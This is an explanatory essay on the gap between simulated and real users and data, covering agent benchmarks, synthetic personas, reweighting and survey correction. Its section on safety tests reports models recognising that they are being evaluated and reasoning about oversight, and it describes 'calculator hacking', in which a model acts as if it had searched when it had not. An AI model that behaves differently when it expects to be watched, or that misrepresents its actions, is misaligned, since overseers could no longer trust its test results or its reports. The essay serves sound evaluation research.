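Software agents use tools to carry out tasks such as changing an order in a shop's database. In τ-bench, a widely used test of such agents, a language model plays a customer with an assigned goal. The agent succeeds if it makes exactly the right changes and gives the customer any information the task requires. Two 2026 studies gave the same tasks to people.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 451 people played the customers in 165 airline and shop tasks. GPT-5.2, the agent serving them, succeeded 63.6% of the time. It did better with most general-purpose models as customers, reaching 77.8% with some. With four models trained to imitate people, it did worse than with real people, which the researchers attribute to those models' poor grasp of complex instructions.

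In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They had first run each task five times with a simulated customer, then picked three tasks at each level from zero to five successes, so the simulated success rate was 50%. The rate with American participants was close, at 45.2%, because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs. The average gap across the six levels was 15.1 points.

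Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks is probably a selection effect. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so tasks chosen because the agent never succeeded tend to go better on a second attempt. Selection does not explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because the average over all the shop tasks was about 68% and repeating the test should have moved the result up towards it. However, the 60% level had only three tasks.

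The agent's success rate also depended on which model played the customer. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and tried four models as the customer, and the success rate on all 115 shop tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. Two equally good agents could therefore score almost nine percentage points apart if they were tested with different simulated customers.

A single simulated customer also cannot represent everyone. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 or over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

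The conversations themselves differed in tone and in how they went wrong:

| | People | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Customer messages with polite words | 19.9% | 39.2% |
| Customer messages with a question | 9.8% | 18.8% |
| Failures caused by the agent | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Failures caused by the customer | 62.2% | 40.0% |

The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each type to get the figures in the last two rows. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would pay too little attention to customers who misunderstand the agent or leave something out. But people who play a role also make mistakes that real customers wouldn't. Someone who actually wants a refund is unlikely to forget to ask for it, so the 62.2% may be too high.

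In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, GPT-4o played a customer and suggested another approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. People were more likely to complain or accuse the agent of being useless. In one task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and asked for help finding the right one. The percentages cover all messages, not only those that followed a mistake, so they are better evidence of a general difference in behaviour than of how people react to errors.

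The same study casts doubt on τ-bench's definition of success. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check had marked as failures. They may have overlooked errors in the database, but the check also fails agents that solve the problem in an unexpected way, and making the simulated customers more realistic would not fix that.

### Patience and disagreement

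People who play a customer with an assigned goal have no reason to lose interest in it. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead used conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a partner for their child. Only some of them eventually paid. At up to three points in each of 374 conversations, Claude read the conversation so far and wrote the customer's next message. A language model then classified both this message and the real one.

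Customers who never paid resisted the agent in 25.1% of real messages but only 13.5% of simulated ones. They seemed to be considering a purchase in 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones. Where a real customer wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked about the price. After a sales pitch, 45% of real replies and 75% of simulated ones suggested the customer was considering the offer. A test with these simulated customers would therefore make sales pressure look far more effective than it is.

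The simulator was much too eager when playing non-buyers and nearly right when playing buyers. Telling it that it could be uninterested removed most of the average error but left the difference between the groups. Chen argues from this difference that the simulator also fails to recognise who will walk away. However, even a perfect simulator would show such a difference, because it has no information about an outcome that depends on the message it is replacing. For example, two customers might have identical conversations until one writes "Busy" and leaves while the other asks about the price and pays. A perfect simulator would produce each reply half the time for both, so it would look too eager beside the first customer and too reluctant beside the second.

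The evidence that the simulated customers were too eager on average is more reliable. Averaged over buyers and non-buyers, about 21% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 14% of simulated ones, and 28% of real messages showed the customer considering a purchase, compared with 43% of simulated ones. The size of the error may be specific to this company and to a culture in which people often refuse indirectly.

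Simulated users can also distort tests of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Such tests often have a simulated user challenge the chatbot's answer. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compared simulated replies with real ones in WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations. When the chatbot disputed a position the user had stated, the main simulator, a GPT model, increased its pushback far less than real users did and tended to repeat its request. Its objections depended more on whether the chatbot was wrong than on whether the chatbot disagreed with it. Another GPT model and two Claude models behaved more like real users, so a chatbot's test result could depend on which simulator was used.

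Liu and colleagues found that simulated users also ask for advice more often than real users do. A test with the wrong mixture of requests gives too much weight to some abilities, as the generated questions did for chatbot C.

Rankings based on generated data can still be reliable on suitable tasks. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites an earlier project, SimulatorArena, in which simulated users ranked AI assistants much as people did. SimulatorArena covered only maths tutoring and document writing.

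### Safety tests that look like tests

Many safety tests place a model in an invented situation where it could, for example, deceive someone or cheat on a task. If the situation looks artificial, the model may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. The title of a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues states that large language models often know when they are being evaluated. OpenAI writes that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which measure whether models act as their developers intend.

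OpenAI has also published figures on how recognisable its tests are. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations as real use or tests, and measured how often its reasoning mentioned the people or systems overseeing it.

| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
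|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Real conversations with a new final reply | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 29.1% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.9% | 1.5% |

A test result can still be right when the model recognises the test. A model probably solves a competition problem the same way whoever is asking, even though the problem is obviously a test. Recognition is a bigger problem when a model could behave well just because it expects someone to check. In the tests for scheming, GPT-5.2's reasoning included a statement that it was in an alignment test in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use.

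The second row of the table describes tests built from real usage. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with identifying information removed, deleted the last reply and had a new model write another. Because the user's messages are real, the model has few clues that it is being tested. Unlike a set of invented emergencies, replayed conversations also show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

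OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared forecasts from simulated deployment with what happened after release. Among types of disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulations correctly predicted an increase or decrease in 12 of 13 cases. Forecasts from a set of prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave were right in 7. The simulations' forecast rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, and one rate was 21 times too low.

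That rate was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that replaying real conversations would have revealed it before release. This method can find failures that nobody anticipated, whereas someone who writes a test scenario usually has a particular failure in mind.

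Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private conversations, but public ones, such as those in WildChat, are a partial substitute. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had models from four companies write new replies to WildChat conversations. They ranked the models by how often GPT-5.4 found a problem in the replies, then compared this ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that uses only generated scenarios. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

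Generated scenarios can therefore rank models much as real conversations do. But both methods showed similar improvement over time, which could produce much of the agreement even if they measured different things. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday failures, such as complying too readily or inventing facts, may drive both rankings. If so, the agreement is little evidence about the rare, serious failures that Petri targets. WildChat also has few conversations in which a model uses tools, and its forecasts for failures linked to tool use had errors about 37 times as large as those of its other forecasts.

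### When generated tests are defensible

Generated tests are useful for early debugging, before a system has users. If a chatbot can't handle a clear, polite request, it will probably struggle with real ones too. Passing is much weaker evidence of how it will handle real requests. Developers should also read the conversations that failed, since the simulated customer caused 40% of the failures that Seshadri and colleagues examined.

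For rare hazards, there may be no practical alternative. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. A generated scenario can produce the dangerous situation directly, but it cannot show how often the situation arises:

rate of failure = frequency of the situation × chance of failure in that situation.

If a model fails in 10% of generated emergencies, and one real conversation in a million involves such an emergency, the expected rate is one failure in ten million conversations. The test measures only the 10%, and that figure is accurate only if the model responds to generated emergencies as it would to real ones. A single serious failure still gives the developer something to fix, even if the real rate is unknown.

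Using simulators to compare systems is defensible if people check some of the results. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard ones. Developers should report whether the ranking stays the same. The results for different dialects suggest that the people should be varied too.

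The human check has to be large enough to detect the difference in question. If two agents each succeed about 60% of the time and people try 100 separate tasks with each, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points. A check of that size can confirm a lead of 20 points, but not one of 5.

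## Methods that bring generated data closer to real data

Each remedy works on only some kinds of error, and some remedies introduce new errors. If a model writes about too many typical patients, for example, a developer can have software choose which patients it writes about. If simulated survey answers run five points too high, a small survey of real people can measure the excess.

### Drawing the facts before writing the text

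Grounding means tying each generated example to a real record, document or statistic. In a common version, software randomly draws facts such as age, sex and occupation from census statistics, and the language model only writes the text around them. Temperature and preference tuning therefore can't change the proportion of women among the people drawn. A company could draw the topic, language and length of customer messages from its usage logs in the same way.

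NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas collection applies this to about 53 million invented people in seven countries. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) describes the American part, which has 6 million people in over 560 occupations. Meyer and Corneil's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* explains the procedure. Software draws five personality scores for each person and converts them into phrases such as "generally reserved". A statistical model fitted to census tables and similar sources draws age, education, occupation, marital status and location. A language model then writes the person's background, skills, goals and hobbies, and in a second request it turns everything into nine short portraits on subjects such as money, health and travel. NVIDIA uses the personas to train its own models, for example by having a language model play them as users who need an agent's help.

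Meyer and Corneil write that the correlations between attributes are "statistically faithful". In *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, Bae (2026) checked this for the million adults in the Korean dataset. The shares of men and women were within 0.1 percentage points of the official figures, and province shares were off by 0.06 points on average, but several relationships between attributes were badly wrong.

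| Share | Personas | Reference data |
|---|---|---|
| Women among plant and machine operators | 29% | 10% |
| Women among managers | 40% | 19% |
| Education graduates in professional jobs | 40% | 83% |
| Computing graduates in professional jobs | 26% | 65% |
| Young men on active military service | 1% | 26% to 29% |

The graduate figures come from a 2018 survey of recent graduates, but the gaps did not shrink when Bae compared only personas aged 23 to 26. The military figure is Bae's estimate for men aged 19 to 22, most of whom face conscription. Among the personas, men in their early thirties were more likely to be serving than men in their early twenties.

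NVIDIA's documentation states that sex, income, education and field of study influence occupation independently, without interactions. This assumption alone does not explain why the link between sex and occupation is too weak, because a generator without interactions could still reproduce that link. First names did follow the real pattern across birth years, and the documentation cites official name statistics as a source for them. The generator probably preserves relationships between variables that it draws together.

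The American personas seem to have a similar fault. About half of their construction labourers are women, compared with 4% in census data. Bae treats this comparison as a preliminary check, and the French personas passed it for all six occupation groups.

The safest way to preserve relationships between variables is to draw complete records of real people from the anonymised files that many statistical agencies publish. Such a file contains every relationship among its variables, including those that nobody thought to model. The developer still has to assume how variables are related if no single file contains them together.

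The choice of personas also affects the simulated answers. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) used 30 personas for each demographic group in a US survey. The answers tended to be less accurate for groups whose personas differed more from the real members in other characteristics, with a correlation of 0.63 between mismatch and error. The rank correlation was only 0.32, so a few badly matched groups may account for much of the relationship.

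### Details that the model adds

Grounding helps only with the facts that software draws from real data. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a language model supplies the rest. Their first set of personas came from a census table that gives age, sex, race and state jointly. In the second set, a model added facts such as income and occupation from fixed lists. The third also included invented opinions and tastes, and in the fourth the model wrote a free description. They produced about a million personas with six open models, then had models answer questions as these people.

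Adding more model-written detail to personas made the results worse. When Li and colleagues simulated the 2024 US presidential election with Llama 3.1 70B, personas built only from census data came closest to the real result. As the model added more detail, the simulated vote moved left until the Democrats won every state. The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, even though the results of those elections were presumably in the models' training data. Personas with more invented detail also tended to prefer an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheap one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*, though the study had no human answers to those questions for comparison.

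The drift may come from the tone of the descriptions, which became more positive as the model wrote more. They often used words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and rarely mentioned hardship. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Li and colleagues did not rewrite the personas in a neutral tone to see whether the drift disappeared. The direction of the drift also depends on the model, since Yi-34B, a Chinese model, leaned to the right when it simulated the 2020 election.

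Developers should therefore take personas' political opinions and incomes from data or leave them out. Invented details make individual personas more believable, but here they made the electorate as a whole less realistic.

### Rewriting real examples

Another form of grounding starts from real texts. In *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), Jiang, Araújo and colleagues had a language model rewrite each example in a dataset to remove unwanted content such as personal information or abuse. The aim is to change each example as little as possible, so the topics and how often they appear come from the source data rather than the model.

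In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro removed abuse from 100,000 pairs of messages posted on 4chan, an internet forum notorious for it. For comparison, it also wrote 100,000 short conversations without source text. ROUGE-2, which measures repetition by the two-word sequences that a pair of texts share, averaged 0.0037 for the original messages, 0.0038 for the rewritten ones and 0.012 for the new conversations. The average distance between text embeddings was 1.1 for the rewritten messages and 0.99 for the new conversations.

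Rewriting thus preserved nearly all of the original variety by the first measure. The comparison with free conversations is less informative, because the model was not asked to write about the topics 4chan users discuss. Fine-tuning a small Gemini model on the rewritten messages gave better evidence of realism. Gemini 1.5 Pro, acting as a judge, failed to recognise that model's replies as generated 31% of the time, up from 4% before the fine-tuning.

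Rewriting does not guarantee privacy. In a test on more than 20,000 sentences, the method removed 99% of personal identifiers, while a commercial detection service found 53%. Removing 99% would still leave about 10,000 identifiers in a collection that had a million. Gemini had also written the test sentences, and real documents may be harder. About a fifth of the numbers the method changed were harmless, such as scientific measurements, which is a problem if the dataset is meant to provide those numbers. Jiang and colleagues leave open how to handle private facts that a reader could work out by combining documents.

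Rewritten data also has the same coverage as its source. A rewritten 4chan dataset still represents people who post on 4chan, and a hospital's rewritten records still leave out patients who never reached the hospital. Removing abuse from the posts deliberately makes the data less faithful to what people wrote.

### More variety, real answers or new weights

Developers without a suitable source can change the prompt, train the model or adjust its output afterwards. Prompting methods that encourage variety, such as Verbalized Sampling, counter mode collapse. But they don't add information about real frequencies, so the generated data can end up with too many unusual people instead of too few.

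Fine-tuning on real responses does supply such information. It helped in SSDataBench but was mostly disappointing in the experiment by Plečko and colleagues. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting on three US survey questions, using four fairly small models. The table gives the error in the estimated average answer as a percentage of the true average.

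| Method | Daily calories | Living standards | Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with demographics | 88% | 48% | 31% |
| Prompt with a persona based on past answers | 82% | 50% | 20% |
| Fine-tuning on earlier rounds of the survey | 7% | 34% | 63% |

Fine-tuning worked well only on the calorie question, which the same people had already answered in the earlier round. Reusing their earlier answers gave an error of 8%. The two opinion questions were new, and on one of them the fine-tuned models did much worse than prompted ones. Real answers seem to help most when the new question closely resembles the old ones, but developers also have the least need for generated data in that case.

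Reweighting leaves the generated examples as they are and changes how much each one counts. The developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of real and generated examples to estimate D(x), the probability that example x is real. If x has frequency p(x) in the real data and q(x) in the generated data, Bayes' rule gives D(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). Rearranging this gives the weight

w(x) = p(x)/q(x) = D(x)/(1 − D(x)).

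In the smoking example, ill smokers make up 6% of the real population but only 2% of the generated records. A perfect classifier gives such a record a 0.06/0.08 = 75% probability of being real, so its weight is 3, and the weighted share is the correct 6%. The weights also correct the shares of the other three combinations of smoking and illness, which restores the missing relationship between the two.

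The same weights can be used to filter the file. If the developer keeps each record with probability w(x)/3, where 3 is the largest weight, the remaining third of the file has the right frequencies. A more obvious filter would keep every record that the classifier rates as more likely to be real than generated. In this example, only ill smokers and healthy non-smokers would remain, so every smoker in the file would be ill.

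Reweighting cannot restore a case that the model never generated. If q(x) is zero, the file contains no record to give a larger weight, and the other records absorb the missing share. Cases that the model generated too seldom cause a milder form of the problem. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population but only 10 of 1,000 generated records. Each of the ten then has a weight of 20, and everything the file shows about the group depends on them. For estimating an overall average, the effective number of records is

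(Σ w)² / Σ w² ≈ 215.

Weighting also works poorly when the classifier is very accurate. Modern detectors recognise almost all generated text, so nearly every generated message would get a weight close to zero, and the few misclassified as real would dominate the weighted data. For text, it is probably better to train the classifier on a few features that matter for the task, such as topic and length, than on the full wording.

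### Correcting an estimate with real answers

Sometimes a researcher needs only one number, such as the share of people who support a policy. Improving the simulation is then an indirect way to get it, and even high accuracy may not be enough if the errors differ between groups. Hullman and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model labelled 90% of examples correctly, yet a regression on its labels was off by about 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

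Prediction-powered inference instead measures the simulation's error on a small human sample and subtracts it. Let f(x) be the simulated answer of a person with profile x. The researcher simulates answers for N profiles from the population and collects real answers yᵢ from n other people, whose answers the model also simulates. The estimate is

(1/N) Σⱼ f(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)).

Suppose 10,000 simulated answers average 62% support for a policy. In a survey of 200 real people, 55% support it, while simulations of those same people average 60%. The simulations are therefore five points too high, and the corrected estimate is 62 − 5 = 57%.

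This equals 55 + (62 − 60). The simulations contribute only the two-point difference between the 10,000 profiles and the 200, which suggests that the survey happened to reach people slightly less favourable than average. If the model is equally biased in both sets, the bias cancels. Both sets must represent the same population, because the method cannot correct for people who refuse to take the survey.

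When the simulations predict individuals poorly, the two-point difference is mostly noise, and including it makes the estimate less precise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore multiply every simulated answer by a weight λ. With very many simulations, the variance of the estimate is

[Var(y) − 2λ Cov(y, f) + λ² Var(f)] / n.

The variance of the estimate is lowest at λ = Cov(y, f)/Var(f), where it equals (1 − ρ²) Var(y)/n and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated answers. The n people then give an estimate as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) people would without simulations. With a correlation of 0.20, about what Peng and colleagues found for digital twins, 200 people give the precision of 200/0.96 ≈ 208. Matching the precision of 400 people would take a correlation of about 0.71.

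If real and simulated answers have the same variance, the best λ equals the correlation between them. In the example, a λ of 0.20 gives an estimate of 55 + 0.20 × 2 = 55.4%. With λ = 1, the estimate would be 57%, and its variance would be 1.6 times that of the survey alone. The 200 real answers combined with the simulated ones would then give an estimate only as precise as a survey of 125 people.

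Krsteski and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added 100 human answers to their simulations. When the simulated answers had full weight, the effective sample size fell by 32% to 43% on average, depending on how they were generated. With the best weight, it rose by 1% to 7%. The average error in the estimates also fell, from 35–86% to about 3–5%, but this was probably mostly due to the human answers, since the best weight (λ) averaged between 0.05 and 0.3.

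The largest test so far also shows small gains. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) applied the method to 83 questions from two large US surveys, one on opinions and one on health. They took the extra profiles from census data on more than three million people. For estimates of averages, the best language models increased the effective sample size by less than 3%. Conventional predictors trained on earlier rounds of the same surveys increased it by 12% for health and 7.5% for opinions. Gains for regression coefficients were usually smaller.

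Language models have an advantage on new questions, which have no earlier answers to train a predictor on. GPT-5-mini's predictions of how people rate their own health had a correlation of 0.44 with the real ratings, nearly matching the correlation for a predictor trained on 1,000 real answers. At that correlation, adding the predictions to a survey of 200 people would make it about as precise as a survey of 249, though health is easier to predict from demographics than most opinions are.

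Human answers used to fine-tune a model cannot also be used to measure its error. Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning and correction, and the error was lowest when 20% went to fine-tuning. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) instead divides human answers between survey questions. It uses past surveys to predict which questions will have the most variation that the simulations don't explain, and allocates the answers accordingly. *mixedsubjects* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) provides software that applies such corrections to estimates of treatment effects in experiments.

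The method corrects an estimate but leaves the simulated answers unchanged, so someone who reuses them for another question gets the original errors. A correction for the whole population can also make the estimate for a subgroup less accurate. When Krsteski and colleagues shifted all the simulated calorie figures by the same correction, the error fell for six of seven groups but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women, so an estimate for women needs its own human sample.

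### An order of checks

Checks need real data that played no part in grounding, fine-tuning or weighting, since generated data can match the statistics behind them by construction. A sensible order starts with the cheapest comparisons:

1. Compare the distribution of each variable with the real one, paying most attention to variables that the language model filled in itself.
2. Compare relationships, beginning with those that the intended use depends on. A classifier trained to separate real from generated records can reveal others, if the developer looks at which variables it relies on.
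3. Repeat both comparisons within every subgroup for which someone will report results or make decisions.
4. List the rare cases that matter and count them. If one is missing, it may be by chance, and a larger file can show whether the model ever generates it.
5. Try the data in their intended use and measure the result on real cases. Good performance here can excuse an earlier failure, such as a wrong base rate that the developer knows how to correct, but only for the use that the developer tested.
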